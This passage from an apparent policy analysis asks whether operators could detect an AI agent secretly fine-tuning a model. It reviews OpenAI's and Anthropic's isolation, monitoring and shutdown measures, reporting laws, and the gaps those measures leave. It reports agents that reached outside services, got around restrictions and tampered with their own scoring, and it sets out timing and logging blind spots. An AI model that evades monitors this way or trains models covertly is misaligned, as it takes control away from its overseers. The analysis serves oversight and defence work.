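| Programs run and files written | A training program and a new 16-gigabyte weight file | The same |
| Approved weights | The new file won't load | The same |

Human approval wouldn't help, because a job of 96 chip-hours is far too small to need it, and a person would have had good reason to approve the test anyway. Assigning chip-hours to jobs wouldn't expose the run either, since every hour belongs to a real job. Someone might ask about the extra three hours, but nobody would notice an extra 22 minutes, because tests of agents easily vary by more than that.

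The records of programs and files would reveal the run in both cases. A test produces answers and scores, and doesn't need to write new weights. A simple automatic rule could flag a new weights file without judging the agent's motives, provided the record identifies the type of file. File size alone isn't enough, because a LoRA file for this model is only about 64 megabytes, and a long test can easily produce that much text. Readings from the chips could support the finding.

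The list of approved weights would catch the run when somebody tried to use the new model. The training would be over by then, but the refusal would let the operator trace the file, the job and the person behind it.

Prevention is simpler in this case. The agent could test the model by sending questions to the operator's ordinary inference servers, without ever controlling a chip.

### What OpenAI changed

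OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards that change as a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. During research, when OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

日本時事新聞 describes three barriers. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the computers underneath, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks access to the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts the security staff and stops the job.

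An agent behind these barriers can't download an open model, rent chips elsewhere or send a checkpoint out unless it breaks through them. But it still works inside a cluster built for training, so isolating it from the internet does little to prevent a training run that uses only what is already in the cluster.

The 35-second halt comes from a central system that OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces. It connects all research jobs that run a model, including those that generate rollouts, run tests or process data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the software serving the model checks whether a job still has permission before answering its next request. Stored permissions can take up to 35 seconds to expire. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default. This already applies to all frontier research jobs.

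Putting the check in the shared servers is a clear improvement, because it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. Only a month earlier, one of OpenAI's agents had left the monitor out of software it was copying.

But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so a faster switch helps only if people are willing to use it on incomplete evidence. In a case on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI's August rules had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. The job stopped only after two and a half hours, and in that time an agent could have finished most of a three-hour fine-tuning run.

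Control Room also stops a model's output. This would silence the agent and hold up reinforcement learning, which needs new rollouts. But ordinary fine-tuning uses existing text, so it could continue until the operator cancelled the training program as well.

The agents with the best opportunity to train something may be those that employees use for everyday work. When employees use them this way, OpenAI's models can reach the internet, Slack, the source code and internal infrastructure, and the company relies more on the models to behave well. It still monitors all frontier inference in this setting, paying special attention to data leaving the company. By default, an automatic reviewer also checks the actions of its programming agent and sends risky ones back to the employee.

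### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, before the incidents it reported in July, because its use of agents had outgrown its older access controls and monitoring. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain model weights, and an automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

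For an agent inside the company, limiting access to weights is probably the most important of these measures. Such an agent might find spare chips and write its own training code, but it can't train a copy of Claude without Claude's weights. Agents that run the systems holding the weights are the most likely to keep that access, so reviewing infrastructure code matters most for them.

After the incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that monitors models during tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, rather than two and a half hours later, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for higher-risk reinforcement learning.

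Monitoring had been weakest during testing. Anthropic acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, although it watched some high-risk tests in real time. The agent in the eight-chip example would have been doing this kind of work.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases of Claude getting around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes them as much less severe than the earlier ones. The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

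### Giving agents less reason to cheat

An honest operator also chooses its agents' tasks, which an outside verifier can't do. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when one can't be solved. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear even if someone has left a connection open. Falsely telling the model that there is no internet can lead it to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

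The same approach would suit a training ban. An operator can tell an agent that it must not train anything and that reporting a missed deadline is acceptable. This might well stop the agent with a million messages to sort, though not an agent with a goal of its own.

A model's earlier training matters too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real reinforcement-learning tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much more serious misconduct, although Anthropic doesn't think such rewards explain every incident.

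In February, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of such cheating. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its training tasks for various problems.

Under a strict inference-only rule, an operator that discovered a bad habit in an approved model couldn't train it out. It could still restrict the agent, change its instructions or switch to another approved model. Regulators should therefore examine how a model behaves as an agent before they approve its weights, and they might need to allow an exception for safety training.

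### How this compares with the recommendation on compute misuse

Clymer and colleagues suggested in April 2025 that developers use three measures to detect and stop unauthorised training runs and other serious misuse of compute by agents: monitoring, limits on the compute available to experiments, and a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents. These measures should work even against a model that tries to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the model can be trusted.

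OpenAI and Anthropic now do much of this. They watch agents much more closely than they did a year ago, and OpenAI has a central way to stop its agents. Clymer and colleagues expected most safety practices to take more than two years to prepare, but the companies made many of these changes within months after something went wrong.

Both companies designed their new measures mainly against break-ins and escapes. OpenAI's automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Anthropic's test classifier looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. An agent that fine-tunes a model on chips it already has permission to use may do none of these. Neither company's August account mentions a check for unauthorised training or a rule that chips load only approved weights.

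That omission is understandable, because training models is their business. But the present safeguards would need additions before an inference-only regime could rely on them. These look fairly easy to make, since under a ban any training program would be a warning sign.

An operator could also follow Clymer and colleagues' recommendation and still miss a small run, because the recommendation concerns large amounts of compute. Even the eight-chip version of the three-hour run uses only 24 chip-hours, or 1/200,000 of what a fleet of 200,000 chips provides in a day.

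Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. OpenAI isolates its frontier training, which partly addresses that criticism. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes a full safety case, as rigorous as those in aviation, as a goal to work towards. These steps make authorised training safer, but an operator can't use them to detect whether an agent has started unauthorised training.

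### Would the operator have to report it?

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The reportable incident closest to covert training is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

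An agent that secretly fine-tuned a small model to sort messages would almost certainly not qualify, but one that removed the safeguards from a copy of a frontier model and hid the copy might qualify, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, so the law might not cover a deceptive agent that runs on one of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, also depends on such thresholds, though its older Preparedness Framework doesn't.

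New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly resemble California's law. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but it applies only to critical incidents. A small covert run would therefore probably go unreported in all three states, unless it was part of something much more dangerous.

Companies can disclose more than the law requires. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement among colleagues. OpenAI also investigates safeguard failures that caused no harm. Anthropic briefed the White House on its October cases and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks, including those they observe in agents used only internally. Such reports would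 cover an agent secretly improving a dangerous model, but again not a small training run with a harmless purpose.

An inference-only regime would need its own reporting rule, because under a strict ban even a harmless training run is a breach. If an operator faced the same penalty for its agent's training as for its own, it would have a strong reason to delete the checkpoint and not report the run. A lighter penalty for prompt reports would encourage reporting, but a cheating operator could then blame its own training on an agent. The verifier would have to see the job records before accepting that explanation.
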